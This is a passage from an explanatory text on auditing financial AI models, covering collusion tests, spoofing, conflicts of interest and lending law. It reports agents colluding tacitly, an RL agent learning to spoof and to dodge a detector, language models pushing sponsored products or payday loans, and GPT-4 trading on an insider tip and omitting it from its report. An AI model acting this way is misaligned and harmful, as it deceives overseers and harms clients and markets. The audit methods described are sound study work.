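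In a real market, the chance of a rise seldom stays the same. The agent may have traded differently on Monday and Tuesday because it expected a fall and then a rise, not because its objective changed. The test therefore works best when the auditor sets the odds or can read the agent's forecast. Some language models also changed their trades at random in a large share of identical reruns, so an auditor should measure how often repeated runs contradict each other before attributing the changes to an unstable objective.

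Passing the test shows only that some objective fits the model's orders, and some prices make the test impossible to fail. For example, if both contracts had cost 10% more on Tuesday than on Monday, any purchases that used up the budget would have passed.

An account's estimated reward may also change over time. When Yang and colleagues grouped their samples by estimated reward, most accounts stayed in one group, but individual samples sometimes fell in the other. They interpret this as fast traders briefly behaving like a different type. A single reward fitted to the whole month would average over such changes.

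### What access to the model adds

An outsider has to wait for informative states to occur. In Yang and colleagues' model, a measure counts as high or low when it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from its average. If the five measures were independent and normally distributed, all of them would be extreme at once about three times in ten million moments. They are probably related, so the true figure should be higher, but a month of records would still contain few such moments. The Gaussian process estimates the reward in rarely seen states from similar states, so the recovered reward is least certain in the unusual conditions that a regulator would want to simulate.

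An auditor with access to the model can create those states. For the market maker above, ten chance observations gave an estimated penalty of 2.85 pence, with a standard error of about 0.7. If the auditor presented the same state 100 times, the standard error would fall to about 0.2.

If the model always gives the same answer in the same state, the auditor learns nothing by repeating the state, but can change it in small steps. Suppose the model sells when selling costs 1 penny a share, and the auditor raises the cost until it waits instead. If its forecast gain from waiting is 1 penny and its inventory penalty is 3 pence, it should switch at a cost of 2 pence. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to assume how random the model is. The auditor still needs to see the model's forecast to work out the penalty, because a forecast gain of 2 pence and a penalty of 4 pence would produce the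 same switching point.

Tests of this kind are still useful when the auditor can read the reward in the code, because the agent may not have learned to pursue it. If the code contains no inventory penalty but the agent behaves as though there were one, its training has given it a different effective objective. The test states have to be realistic, since an agent's response to an order book that could never exist reveals little about its trading. To test whether several agents are colluding, the auditor can also force one to depart from its usual action and measure how its rivals respond.

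### Models that only forecast

Many trading models have no reward over orders to recover. Bacoyannis and colleagues distinguish between models whose output feeds a separate decision process and agents trained to make the decisions themselves. A forecasting model is trained only to predict accurately, so any risk aversion in the orders comes from the rule that turns its forecasts into positions.

An auditor could still apply inverse reinforcement learning to the orders, but the result would describe the whole system, not just the model. If the firm stops the system from holding more than $2 million of any share, the orders would look like those of an agent that strongly dislikes larger positions, even if neither the model nor the trading rule penalizes them. If the firm then raised the limit to $3 million, the recovered reward would change even though the model had not. An auditor with access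 to the system would find it easier to read the rule and the limits and test the forecasts separately.

Even a system trained by reinforcement learning may not have a single reward. Bacoyannis and colleagues trained separate policies for aggressive and passive orders, each with its own short-term reward, and then trained longer-term policies to combine them. They also imposed external constraints. An auditor who fitted one reward to all the orders would get a blend that their engineers never wrote.

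A forecasting model can still have a bias that serves someone's purpose, and the auditor can look for that bias in the forecasts. A model that treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, in proportion to their size, should predict the median, so about half of outcomes will be higher than forecast. If 75% of outcomes are higher, the model behaves as though each point of overestimation were three times as bad as a point of underestimation. A cautious developer may have chosen that deliberately, but it could also be an ordinary error, for example if the model learned from a falling market and is now forecasting a rising one.

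## Testing trading agents for collusion and manipulation

Two trading agents can each be rewarded only for their own profit and still end up sharing the profit a monopolist would earn. Estimating each agent's reward from its orders wouldn't reveal this, because each agent is pursuing its own profit. An auditor needs to know how one agent would react if the other traded more aggressively. If the agents have settled into a stable pattern, the auditor may have to make one of them trade more aggressively to find out.

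### Competition and cartels in the Kyle market

Most of the trading experiments use a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, a few informed traders learn what an asset is worth and place orders. Noise traders also buy and sell, for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker sees only the total of all the orders, so it can't tell who knows something, and it moves the price in proportion to the total:

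price change = λ × total orders

An informed trader who orders more shares profits on more of them but earns less on each, because a larger order pushes the price closer to the true value. A trader's intensity is the size of its order per unit of value, measured here relative to the typical size of the noise traders' order.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives benchmarks for two informed traders: each has an intensity of 0.71 in competition and 0.53 in a cartel. If the noise traders' order is typically 100 shares, to buy or sell, and a share is worth £1 more than the market expects, each share ordered moves the price by 0.47p.

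| What the two traders do | Shares ordered | Price rise | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 71 each | 67p | £23.57 each |
| Form a cartel | 53 each | 50p | £26.52 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 80 and 53 | 62.5p | £29.83 for the cheat, £19.89 for the other |

Competition here means a Nash equilibrium, in which neither trader could earn more by changing only its own order. The cartel earns 12.5% more than the competitive profit if the market maker keeps the same pricing rule, but only about 6% more if the market maker re-estimates λ to suit the smaller orders.

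A trader that cheats gains an extra £3.31 once, but loses £2.95 in every later period if the other trader responds by competing permanently. The threat of this response deters cheating as long as the trader weights each period's profit at least 53% as heavily as the previous period's. Without a threat of this kind, a trader that maximises only its own profit should cheat.

### Two routes to higher profits

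Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had already found threats of this kind among learning algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their agents, Q-learners like some of the simulated fund investors described earlier, set the prices of competing products. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

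In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended this work to trading. They replaced the informed traders in a Kyle market with Q-learners, and added investors who buy when the price looks low and ignore news about the asset's value. The Q-learners did not communicate. Each knew the asset's current value and remembered the last period's value and price. The Q-learners earned more than the competitive profit at every noise level they were tested at, but the reasons differed between levels.

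When there was little noise, the agents punished deviations and earned profits about 10% above the competitive level. The researchers pushed the price with an unexpected order from the noise traders, which an agent could mistake for cheating. The agents ignored a push equal to 0.25% of their usual order. They responded to pushes of 2.5% or more by trading aggressively for about two periods, and the strength of the response depended little on the size of the push. When the researchers hid the last period's price from the agents, the extra profit disappeared.

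When noise was high, the agents did not respond to a push, yet they still traded cautiously and earned more than competing agents would. Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in learning, similar to the hot stove effect that made those investors abandon healthy funds. Suppose an aggressive order earns £10 on average with large swings, and a cautious one earns £8 with small swings. After each order, the agent's new estimate for that type of order is 85% of the old estimate plus 15% of the latest result. One loss of £40 cuts the estimate for the aggressive order from £10 to £2.50, so the agent switches to the cautious order and rarely goes back. A lucky result has a less lasting effect, because the agent keeps placing the order and later results bring the estimate back down. If every agent gives up on aggressive orders, they all earn more.

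The researchers call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The finance writer Aaron Brown has objected that neither is collusion. He has a good case, since the agents never agree on anything and, on the second route, don't even react to each other. Dou and colleagues answer by defining collusion by behaviour instead of intent. Under their definition, traders collude if they jointly earn more than they would in competition and if each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Both routes meet this definition, but only the first would if collusion also required traders to punish those who deviate.

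The definition affects the remedy. A better algorithm could correct the learning bias but might make punishment more effective. Dou and colleagues doubt that firms would choose to correct the bias. When the researchers let the agents choose how advanced their own learning would be, the agents tended to settle on less advanced versions, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone.

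### Why profits and orders can't settle it

Researchers often summarise an outcome with an index that is 0 in competition and 1 in a cartel:

index = (competitive orders − actual orders) / (competitive orders − cartel orders)

A trader that follows a fixed rule can score almost anything on this index, depending on how much noise there is in the market. Suppose two traders each order 88 shares for every £1 of value, whatever the noise. The competitive and cartel orders both grow in proportion to the noise, so 88 shares can be more than either of them when there is little noise and less than either when there is a lot. Tran and Yu compared this rule with two copies of the language model Qwen3-8B.

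| Typical noise order | Index if both traders always order 88 | Index for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shares | −6.0 | −5.10 |
| 100 shares | −1.0 | −1.16 |
| 200 shares | 1.5 | 1.37 |

The two copies were barely adjusting to the market, but an auditor who looked only at the first row would think they were competing fiercely, and one who looked only at the last would conclude that they had formed a cartel.

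High profits can likewise be mistaken for a sign of collusion. Tran and Yu trained a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having it trade against itself. It learned to set the size of its order to the number its prompt gave as the asset's value. In a very noisy market, this happened to earn 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. But the model placed the same orders when it had no rival to collude with.

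### Copying the market and forcing a deviation

Tran and Yu's audit looks for enforcement directly. Its main part is a deviation test:

1. Run the market for a while, then copy it, including each agent's history and notes and the random draws still to come.
2. In the copy, force one agent to depart from its usual action for one period.
3. Let both versions continue and compare what the other agent does.
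4. Calculate whether the agent that deviated earned more than it did in the original.

Suppose two firms both charge $1.81, and the auditor makes one of them charge $1.63 in the copy. If the other firm then charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but $1.81 in the original, its response is 1, meaning it matched the whole cut. In this game, even a firm that only maximises its current profit would match between 0.29 and 0.44 of a cut, so a response counts as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that. In the trading market, the baseline is a response of zero.

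Sharing the random draws keeps the two versions of the market identical until the deviation, so a few tests can reveal a small effect. The method works less well for language models that the auditor has to rent. When the researchers copied a market without forcing any deviation, the two versions agreed in 94% to 98% of calls to a model on their own servers, but in only 23% to 45% of calls to one of OpenAI's models. The extra variation makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them.

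The audit adds three checks. The first uses placebos, which are agents with nothing to gain from a cartel, such as a lone trader or one that cares only about the current period. If placebos produce the same orders as the agents being tested, those orders aren't evidence of strategy. The second changes the scale, for example by multiplying all prices by ten, which leaves a true equilibrium unaffected but exposes rules tied to particular numbers. The third uses agents known to punish cheats, to show whether the test can detect punishment. Traders that were prompted to punish cheats and could see each other's orders responded clearly.

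The test did not detect one set of known punishers, which had the same kind of instructions but saw only the total order flow. Noise set off their punishments when nobody had cheated, and they did not respond measurably to real deviations. Negative results from markets where agents see only total orders are therefore weaker evidence, because the test might miss a punisher there. The result also suggests that punishment would be hard to sustain in such a market, since the agents, like the auditor, have difficulty telling cheating from noise.

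### What the audit found

In the pricing game, Q-learners punished a rival's forced price cut by cutting their own price 1.3 times as much, and deviating lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found.

In the trading market with ordinary noise, Q-learners that gave weight to future profits moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel levels in their orders, and 46% of the way in profit. When one was forced to trade more aggressively, its rival did not react, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of one period's competitive profit. Short-sighted Q-learners, which future punishment could not deter, traded even more cautiously. The effect disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed, which supports the learning bias that Dou and colleagues described. With very little noise, the rivals responded on average, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable.

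Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B to set prices against three kinds of rival. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The product cost $1 to supply, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. The profits and responses in the table are from the first training run against each kind of rival.

| Rival in training | Price when paired with its copy | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
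|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | $1.50 | 1.05 | None | No, the price is already near the competitive level |
| One that copies the agent's last price | $2.00 | 1.50 | None | Yes |
| One that often cheats | $2.00 | 1.49 | Matches it in full | No, in four of nine training runs |

The agents in the last two rows charge the same price and earn nearly the same profit. The agent trained against a copycat learned that cutting its own price is unprofitable, but it didn't learn to punish anyone else's cuts. The agent trained against a cheat learned to match cuts because this won back customers, so two copies of it unintentionally punished each other's cuts. The punishment was also weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable even in the first run.

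None of the language models learned to start a price war, the more expensive response, which would have stopped the rival from cheating in training. In each of the nine runs, the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war, the model learned to start them in all four runs, though mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced one. A clean audit result may therefore mean only that the agent's training never led it to try punishing its rival. More training, or a rival that rewards the first small steps towards a price war, could change the result.

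The audit also covered untrained language models, which were told to maximise profit but given no practice. None of these models punished in the 24 trading tests where agents could see each other's orders. A typical test could have detected a response about a sixth as large as that of the known punishers. GPT-5.5 traded at the competitive level. In the pricing game, one of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, punished. It matched 10% price cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

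The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, about four-fifths of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated. A compliance team that searched agents' notes for mentions of price wars would raise false alarms. It would also miss the pricing agents that matched every price cut, because those agents produced no notes.

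### Execution agents that did punish

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, got a different result with agents that sell large holdings. Two agents each had 100 units to sell in ten steps. Every sale lowered the price for both, so if they competed, each would rush to sell before the other. Both would lose less if they each sold ten units a step. In all ten separately trained pairs, both agents had lower costs than they would in competition, but higher costs than with full cooperation.

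To find a deviation worth making, the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed version of the average selling schedule, and it found a cheaper schedule. They then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that schedule and let it act freely afterwards. The other agent could see only the price and its own trades. It sold more in steps two to five and less later, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell.

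In all ten pairs, whichever agent deviated lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. On average, the punisher earned about as much as it would have by keeping to its usual schedule. Nearby schedules would have earned the punisher more and hurt the deviator less, so the response was not simply the punisher's best way to protect itself.

This is good evidence that the tested deviation was unprofitable, but weaker evidence that the agents had learned to punish cheating as such. Tran and Yu's Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they were responding to any surprise, not only to undercutting. Koulouris and Campajola did not report a test that forced an agent to sell too slowly. If the other agent also sped up in that case, "punishment" would be a misleading name for the response.

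During training, trades resembling the deviation became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then declined. The researchers consider this consistent with deterrence, but the agents' random experimentation also decreased until episode 30,000, which alone would make unusual trades rarer.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Noise | What the agents can see | Response to a deviation | Enough to deter it? |
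|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues, Q-learners | Low | Value, last value and last price | Aggressive trading for about two periods | Approximately, in numerical tests |
| Tran and Yu, Q-learners | Ordinary | Value and a measure of last period's orders | None | No |
| Tran and Yu, Q-learners | Low | Value and last price | Weak | No |
| Koulouris and Campajola, neural networks | Almost none | Past prices and own trades | Faster selling | Yes |

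The agents punished only where they could detect a deviation. In the execution experiment, the punisher changed its sales by less than about a tenth of a unit per step, and a sale of that size moves the price by 0.001%. The agents could react to such small changes because the simulated price hardly moved for any other reason. In a real market, ordinary price movements would hide them. Dou and colleagues prove a related result, that fully rational traders cannot sustain a cartel by watching the price if there is too much noise.

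They also prove that this kind of cartel fails at any level of noise if the market has too few investors who ignore news. Prices then respond so strongly to informed orders that the traders have to be cautious even without a cartel, and cautious orders are hard to detect from the price. The basic Kyle market has no investors who ignore news in this way, so Tran and Yu's finding that rivals did not react at ordinary noise levels agrees with the theory more than it contradicts it.

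Other studies find less collusion, or none. Tran and Yu cite Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), who found that pricing agents using neural networks settled nearer the competitive price than Q-learners do. They also cite Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), who found that language models collude less when they differ from one another. Tran and Yu themselves tested whether trading agents learn to punish rivals. Even in the most favourable setting, with the rival's orders visible and longer episodes, Qwen3-1.7B ended up at the competitive level.

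Differences between agents matter for real markets because the experiments mostly pair agents of the same design. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm and settings. Their simulations also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during US trading hours, the shortest would take more than three years and the longest more than 8,000. A firm can train its agent much faster in a simulator, but the agent would not face other firms' agents until it entered the live market. The more realistic danger is that several firms buy the same trained model, so their agents trade against copies of themselves. Tran and Yu's cheat-trained agents would enforce high prices in that situation without having trained together.

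The simulations show that trading agents can collude without communicating, and under what conditions, but they can't show how common this is. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. They cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms have raised the prices of goods in real markets. That evidence may not apply to trading, because shops can usually see a competitor's price exactly, while traders have to infer each other's orders from a noisy total.

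A supervisor could still run the deviation test on real agents if firms supplied copies for a shared simulator. If the test shows that the agents punish deviations, their developers could retrain them not to. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), whom Koulouris and Campajola cite, penalised agents for changing their behaviour in response to past actions and added artificial examples of deviations that went unpunished. They report weaker retaliation and less collusion. If the collusion instead comes from a learning bias or a fixed rule, this retraining would not address it, and the developers would need to change how the agents learn or rewrite their instructions.

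### Learning to mislead other traders

An agent that is rewarded only for profit may also learn to manipulate the market. The best-known example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it means to cancel, to make others think there is more supply or demand than there is. The experiments above could not reveal this, because their simulated markets have no order book in which an unfilled order could influence other traders.

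David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) tested whether a trading agent would learn to spoof in a simulated market with many other traders. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a separate model to recognise its sequences of orders. He then replaced the program with an RL agent rewarded only for profit, and the agent learned by itself that spoofing was its best strategy. When Byrd used the recogniser to lower the agent's reward for suspicious sequences, the agent stopped spoofing. It still made a profit, but less than it could have by spoofing.

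Suppose misleading orders let an agent buy more cheaply and save £20 each time, but there is a 10% chance that someone accepts them first, at a loss of £50. The average gain is £15, so an agent that tries the tactic often enough will adopt it. This agent is reliable in the sense used earlier, but its reward is wrong.

If a recogniser catches 60% of these sequences, the penalty has to exceed £25 to make them unprofitable. But the agent learns to avoid the penalty, which isn't quite the same as learning to avoid misleading people. With a £25 penalty, a variation that the recogniser catches only 20% of the time would cost the agent £5 on average and could still be worthwhile. The validator should therefore check the finished agent with a second detector that was not used in its training. A heavier penalty also has a drawback, because honest traders cancel orders too. A market maker that the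 recogniser often flags by mistake may become slow to withdraw outdated prices.

The behaviour is hard to spot in an order record for the same reason, and market-abuse law often depends on the trader's intent. A validator with a copy of the market can instead test whether the agent benefits from having its orders filled. In one copy, the validator fills the suspicious order immediately. An agent that placed the order to trade should carry on as planned, while one that placed it to mislead other traders will usually try to reverse the trade. In another copy, the validator hides the order from the other traders. If the order would never have been filled but hiding it removes the agent's profit, the profit came from how other traders reacted to the order.

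Neither result is conclusive by itself. An honest agent may reverse a trade because of new information, and a large genuine order also affects other traders. A consistent pattern over hundreds of orders would be much harder to explain innocently.

The simulated traders also have to react to unfilled orders as real traders do. If they ignore the order book, spoofing can't be profitable, and an agent trained among them will show no sign of it. Zheng's manipulators were given a reward designed to produce manipulation, so they don't show how often profit alone would lead to it. In Byrd's experiment, profit alone did lead a simple agent to manipulate one simulated market. A firm that trains a trading agent on profit should therefore test for manipulation in its own simulator, with traders that respond to the order book.

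## Testing whether a model that trades for clients serves them

Spoofing and collusion harm other market participants. A firm that invests or trades for clients can also harm those clients, even when its software does its stated task perfectly. A robo-adviser, a program that chooses and manages a client's portfolio, may keep exactly to a target mix of assets that the firm chose because it earns more from it. A broker's order router may deliver every order within milliseconds to whichever trading firm pays the broker most.

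### Holding the client fixed

An auditor can look for this conflict by keeping the client's needs the same, changing what the firm earns, and checking whether the model's decision changes. A similar test for lenders that price by willingness to pay compares borrowers of equal risk.

Suppose an adviser program chooses between two funds that track the same index and charge clients the same fee. The auditor runs 1,000 client profiles through it twice. In one run, fund X pays the firm a commission, and in the other, fund Y does. If the program's choice depends only on the client, switching the commission should not affect it. If 120 clients get a different fund in the two runs, and 90 of those changes follow the commission while 30 go against it, the commission almost certainly influences the choice. Random changes would split 60–60, give or take five or six. Counting changes in both directions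 is important for language models because they change some of their answers on any rerun.

The test can miss a conflict of interest that managers built into the program. If they chose a fixed rule years ago with the firm's earnings in mind, the program will make the same choice whatever the auditor tells it about commissions. The auditor then has to find out how the managers chose the rule.

### Cash in Schwab's automated portfolios

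In 2015, the US broker Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which it advertised as having no advisory or hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients until November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their money stayed in cash. Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest on those loans and the interest it paid to clients.

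In a made-up example, a client invests £50,000 and the adviser keeps 10% of it in cash. The firm's bank pays the client 0.5% on that £5,000 and lends it at 2.5%, so the firm earns £100 a year. This works as a fee of 0.2% of the whole portfolio, but it appears on no list of charges. If the £5,000 would have earned 3% in bonds, the client is £125 a year worse off.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed in June 2022 to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The sum consisted of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in surrendered gains and interest. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the cash share "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab called cash a key part of any sound investment strategy through different market cycles. The SEC's finding that clients took the same risk for a lower return is hard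 to reconcile with that defense, although some cash can cushion a fall in the market. The charges concerned what Schwab told clients, so the case doesn't establish how much cash would have been right.

A validator who checked only that the software held the stated share of cash and rebalanced on time would have found no fault. To apply the fixed-client test, the auditor could ask the portfolio team what cash share it would choose if an unrelated bank held the money and kept the margin. If the team would choose 4% and the firm uses 10%, the other six percentage points probably serve the firm. This problem can arise without machine learning, and replacing the allocation software with a better model would not have helped if managers still fixed the cash share.

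### Identical orders through six accounts

US brokers often send small investors' orders to wholesalers, trading firms such as Citadel and Virtu that fill the orders themselves instead of passing them to an exchange. Some wholesalers pay brokers for these orders, which gives a broker a reason to choose the wholesaler that pays the most over the one with the best prices. Brokers have a legal duty to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available, but a client who sees only one price can't tell whether another broker would have got a better one.

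For *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues opened six accounts at five brokers and sent the same orders through them simultaneously. They placed 85,000 orders worth $16 million between December 2021 and June 2022. Most were for about $100 of a stock, which they sold about half an hour later. They traded with their own money and lost about $23,000, according to WashU Olin's *Study finds 'astonishing' differences in brokers' pricing of stock trades* (2022).

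A wholesaler has to match the best price on the exchanges and may beat it. If the best bid is $258.80 and the best offer is $258.90, a buyer who pays $258.87 saves 3 cents, or 30% of the spread. A buyer who saves 50% trades at the midpoint, which counts as costing nothing. The costs in this table leave out commissions.

| Account | Commission | Payment to the broker per share | Saving as a share of the spread | Cost of buying and selling |
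|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | No | 0.099 cents | 47.2% | 0.07% |
| E-Trade | No | 0.180 cents | 36.1% | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | No | None | 35.8% | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | No | 0.215 cents | 26.8% | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | No | Yes, amount unavailable | 19.5% | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | Yes | None | 18.8% | 0.46% |

Buying and selling $10,000 of shares would cost about $7 through the cheapest account and $46 through the most expensive. Payments from wholesalers don't explain the gap. The most expensive account took none and also charged a commission. Robinhood's clients saved 3.4 cents a share less than TD Ameritrade's, but Robinhood received only about 0.12 cents a share more from wholesalers.

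The two Interactive Brokers accounts come closest to a fixed-client test, because they share a broker and only one involves payments. Orders in the two accounts got almost identical prices. The comparison isn't perfect, since the accounts may attract different customers and wholesalers may price their orders accordingly.

Most of the variation came from wholesalers giving different brokers different prices for the same trade. When orders from TD Ameritrade and Robinhood went to the same wholesaler, the gap in savings was 22.5% of the spread, the same as when they went to different ones. Schwarz and colleagues found suggestive evidence that wholesalers charge more when a broker's customers cost more to trade with, for instance because those customers are better informed or tend to buy the same shares at the same time. With only six accounts, the experiment can't rule out a small effect of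 payments.

A broker can also serve its clients badly without being paid to. *Who Is Minding the Store* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study with 150,000 trades, found that some wholesalers were consistently more expensive than others for the same broker's clients, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, routing orders by wholesalers' past performance cut trading costs by 34%. The real saving might be smaller, because a wholesaler could change its prices once it received more orders. A router that never changes its routing would probably pass a fixed-client test that varied only the payments, so the auditor should also vary the prices clients get and check that the router responds.

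These routing decisions don't need machine learning either. But a broker that trained a router with reinforcement learning could build the same conflict into it by adding the wholesaler's payment to the reward.

### Language models told who pays

A firm can give a language model a conflict of interest by adding a sentence to its prompt. The most direct experiments on this involve flights, books and loans rather than investments.

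Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, had 23 models recommend one of two flights. The prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain the results.

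Averages hid large differences between customers. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and to 27% of the others. An auditor who tested a model with only one kind of client could therefore get a misleading result.

The models were less protective when the sponsor was a payday lender and the user was in financial trouble. GPT-5.1 recommended such loans in 71% of trials. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on other models. Two older OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and ten openly available models did so in 96% of theirs. The researchers counted any mention of a lender as promotion, but they read 30 of the replies and found that this rarely included a warning by mistake. Customers looking for flights could largely avoid sponsored recommendations by first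 asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the ten open models' rate of such recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%.

People do act on such recommendations. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) reports that 22.4% of those using a search engine chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance, compared with 61.2% of those using a language model that promoted the sponsored books.

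Liu's own test compares a sales message from a model that knows the commission with a plain list of facts about the same trip. Simulated travellers accepted 7.7 more trips per 100 after the sales message than after the list. The sample contained only travellers who were close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary customers would probably be smaller. The test also mixes the effect of the commission with the effect of sales language. Comparing two sales messages that differed only in the commission would separate the two effects.

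### Preferences that nobody put in the prompt

An investment model may favour some shares even if nobody profits from its choice. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on 427 large US companies. They gave each model equal numbers of invented reasons to buy and to sell a share, each with a predicted price move of 5%, and asked it ten times whether to buy or sell. The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" decisions, divided by ten. A model that chose at random, with equal odds, would score about 0.25 on average.

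Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 in every sector, so it nearly always made the same choice about a given company. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48, not far above what a coin flip would score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a preference for large companies, but the score doesn't distinguish favourable choices from unfavourable ones, so it could equally mean that the model has firmer opinions about famous companies. Their evidence on strategy is clearer. Given one argument that a recent price trend would continue and another that it would reverse, four of the six models significantly favoured a reversal.

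All the models reversed almost every decision when the prompt contained only evidence against these preferences. Reversals became much rarer if the prompt also included some support for the model's original view, even though the contrary reasons outnumbered the supporting ones. In the test of strategies, most models changed their decision less than 60% of the time when the contrary reasons predicted a 15% move and the supporting ones only 5%.

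This resistance to new claims isn't always a fault, since an analyst who knew a company well might also discount a few of them. But a model that keeps betting against price trends badly serves a client who asks for a fund that follows them. Lee and colleagues also warn that their design is poorly suited to reasoning models, which can simply add up the predicted moves. The results may therefore not carry over to newer systems.

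The role in the prompt can also shift a model's judgement, even when the prompt doesn't mention money. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) examined how DeepSeek-V3.1 read 3,575 company filings in nine roles, such as risk manager, short seller and sell-side analyst. The gap between the most and least favourable readings of the same filing averaged 0.66 points for property companies and 0.52 for utilities. For comparison, the risk manager's average score across all sectors was −0.30. A firm that tells its model to act as a sell-side analyst may get more favourable advice than one that asks for a risk manager, and neither prompt would look improper.

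Firms may eventually be able to set such preferences inside the model. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) tests whether adjusting a single neuron can move an investment preference towards a chosen target. If that works reliably, a firm could make the model favour its own funds without saying so in the prompt. Changing the stated commission would not reveal this, so the auditor should also swap the funds' names while keeping their costs, holdings and records the same. If the model still recommends the same name after the swap, it has a preference that the client's needs can't explain.

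### GPT-4 and the insider tip

In a 2023 simulation, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. As *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) recounts, the model received an insider tip, traded on it, and left the tip out of its report to a fictional manager. The prompt did not tell it to lie. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a firm would need to rerun the simulation with its own model and prompt.

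The wording of the prompt substantially changed the chance of an insider trade, even though the tip and the pressure stayed the same. Some versions were permissive or stressed profit, while others strongly discouraged such trades. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* concludes that GPT-4 was continuing a story the researchers had set up, and that the experiment doesn't show an independent aim to deceive.

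That conclusion seems right, but it is only partly reassuring. Real firms also give their staff and software profit targets, so a prompt that leads a model to trade on inside information could be realistic. The prompt also did not ask the model to conceal what it had done. The cause of the behaviour matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the behaviour disappears when the firm rewrites the prompt, the firm can keep the model and test the new wording. If it persists across many reasonable prompts, the firm needs a different model, or a control that keeps inside information away from the current one.

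A false report by itself is weak evidence of concealment, because language models often give inaccurate reasons for innocent decisions. To check for this, a tester could present the inside tip as public news in half the runs. If the agent cites the tip in 95 of 100 reports when it is public but only 10 of 100 when it is inside information, ordinary inaccuracy can't explain the difference. The agent might still be playing a dishonest manager because the scenario resembles a familiar story. To test that, the tester could keep the tip and the profit target but replace the role of manager with a plain request to choose trades and list the information behind each one.

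## What the law requires of lenders and trading firms

Lenders and trading firms have legal duties that courts and regulators can enforce, whereas a US bank does not break the law by ignoring the guidance on model risk. Legislators wrote most of these laws before machine learning was common. Depending on the law, a firm may have to show that its model works reliably, give true reasons for a decision or, less often, justify the model's objective.

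### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific main reasons or explains how to get them. Stating only that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

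The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to match the factors that the lender scored. The lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. With these made-up scores, as with the Shapley values earlier, the choice of comparison changes the main reason.

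| | Points for card use | Points for arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 |
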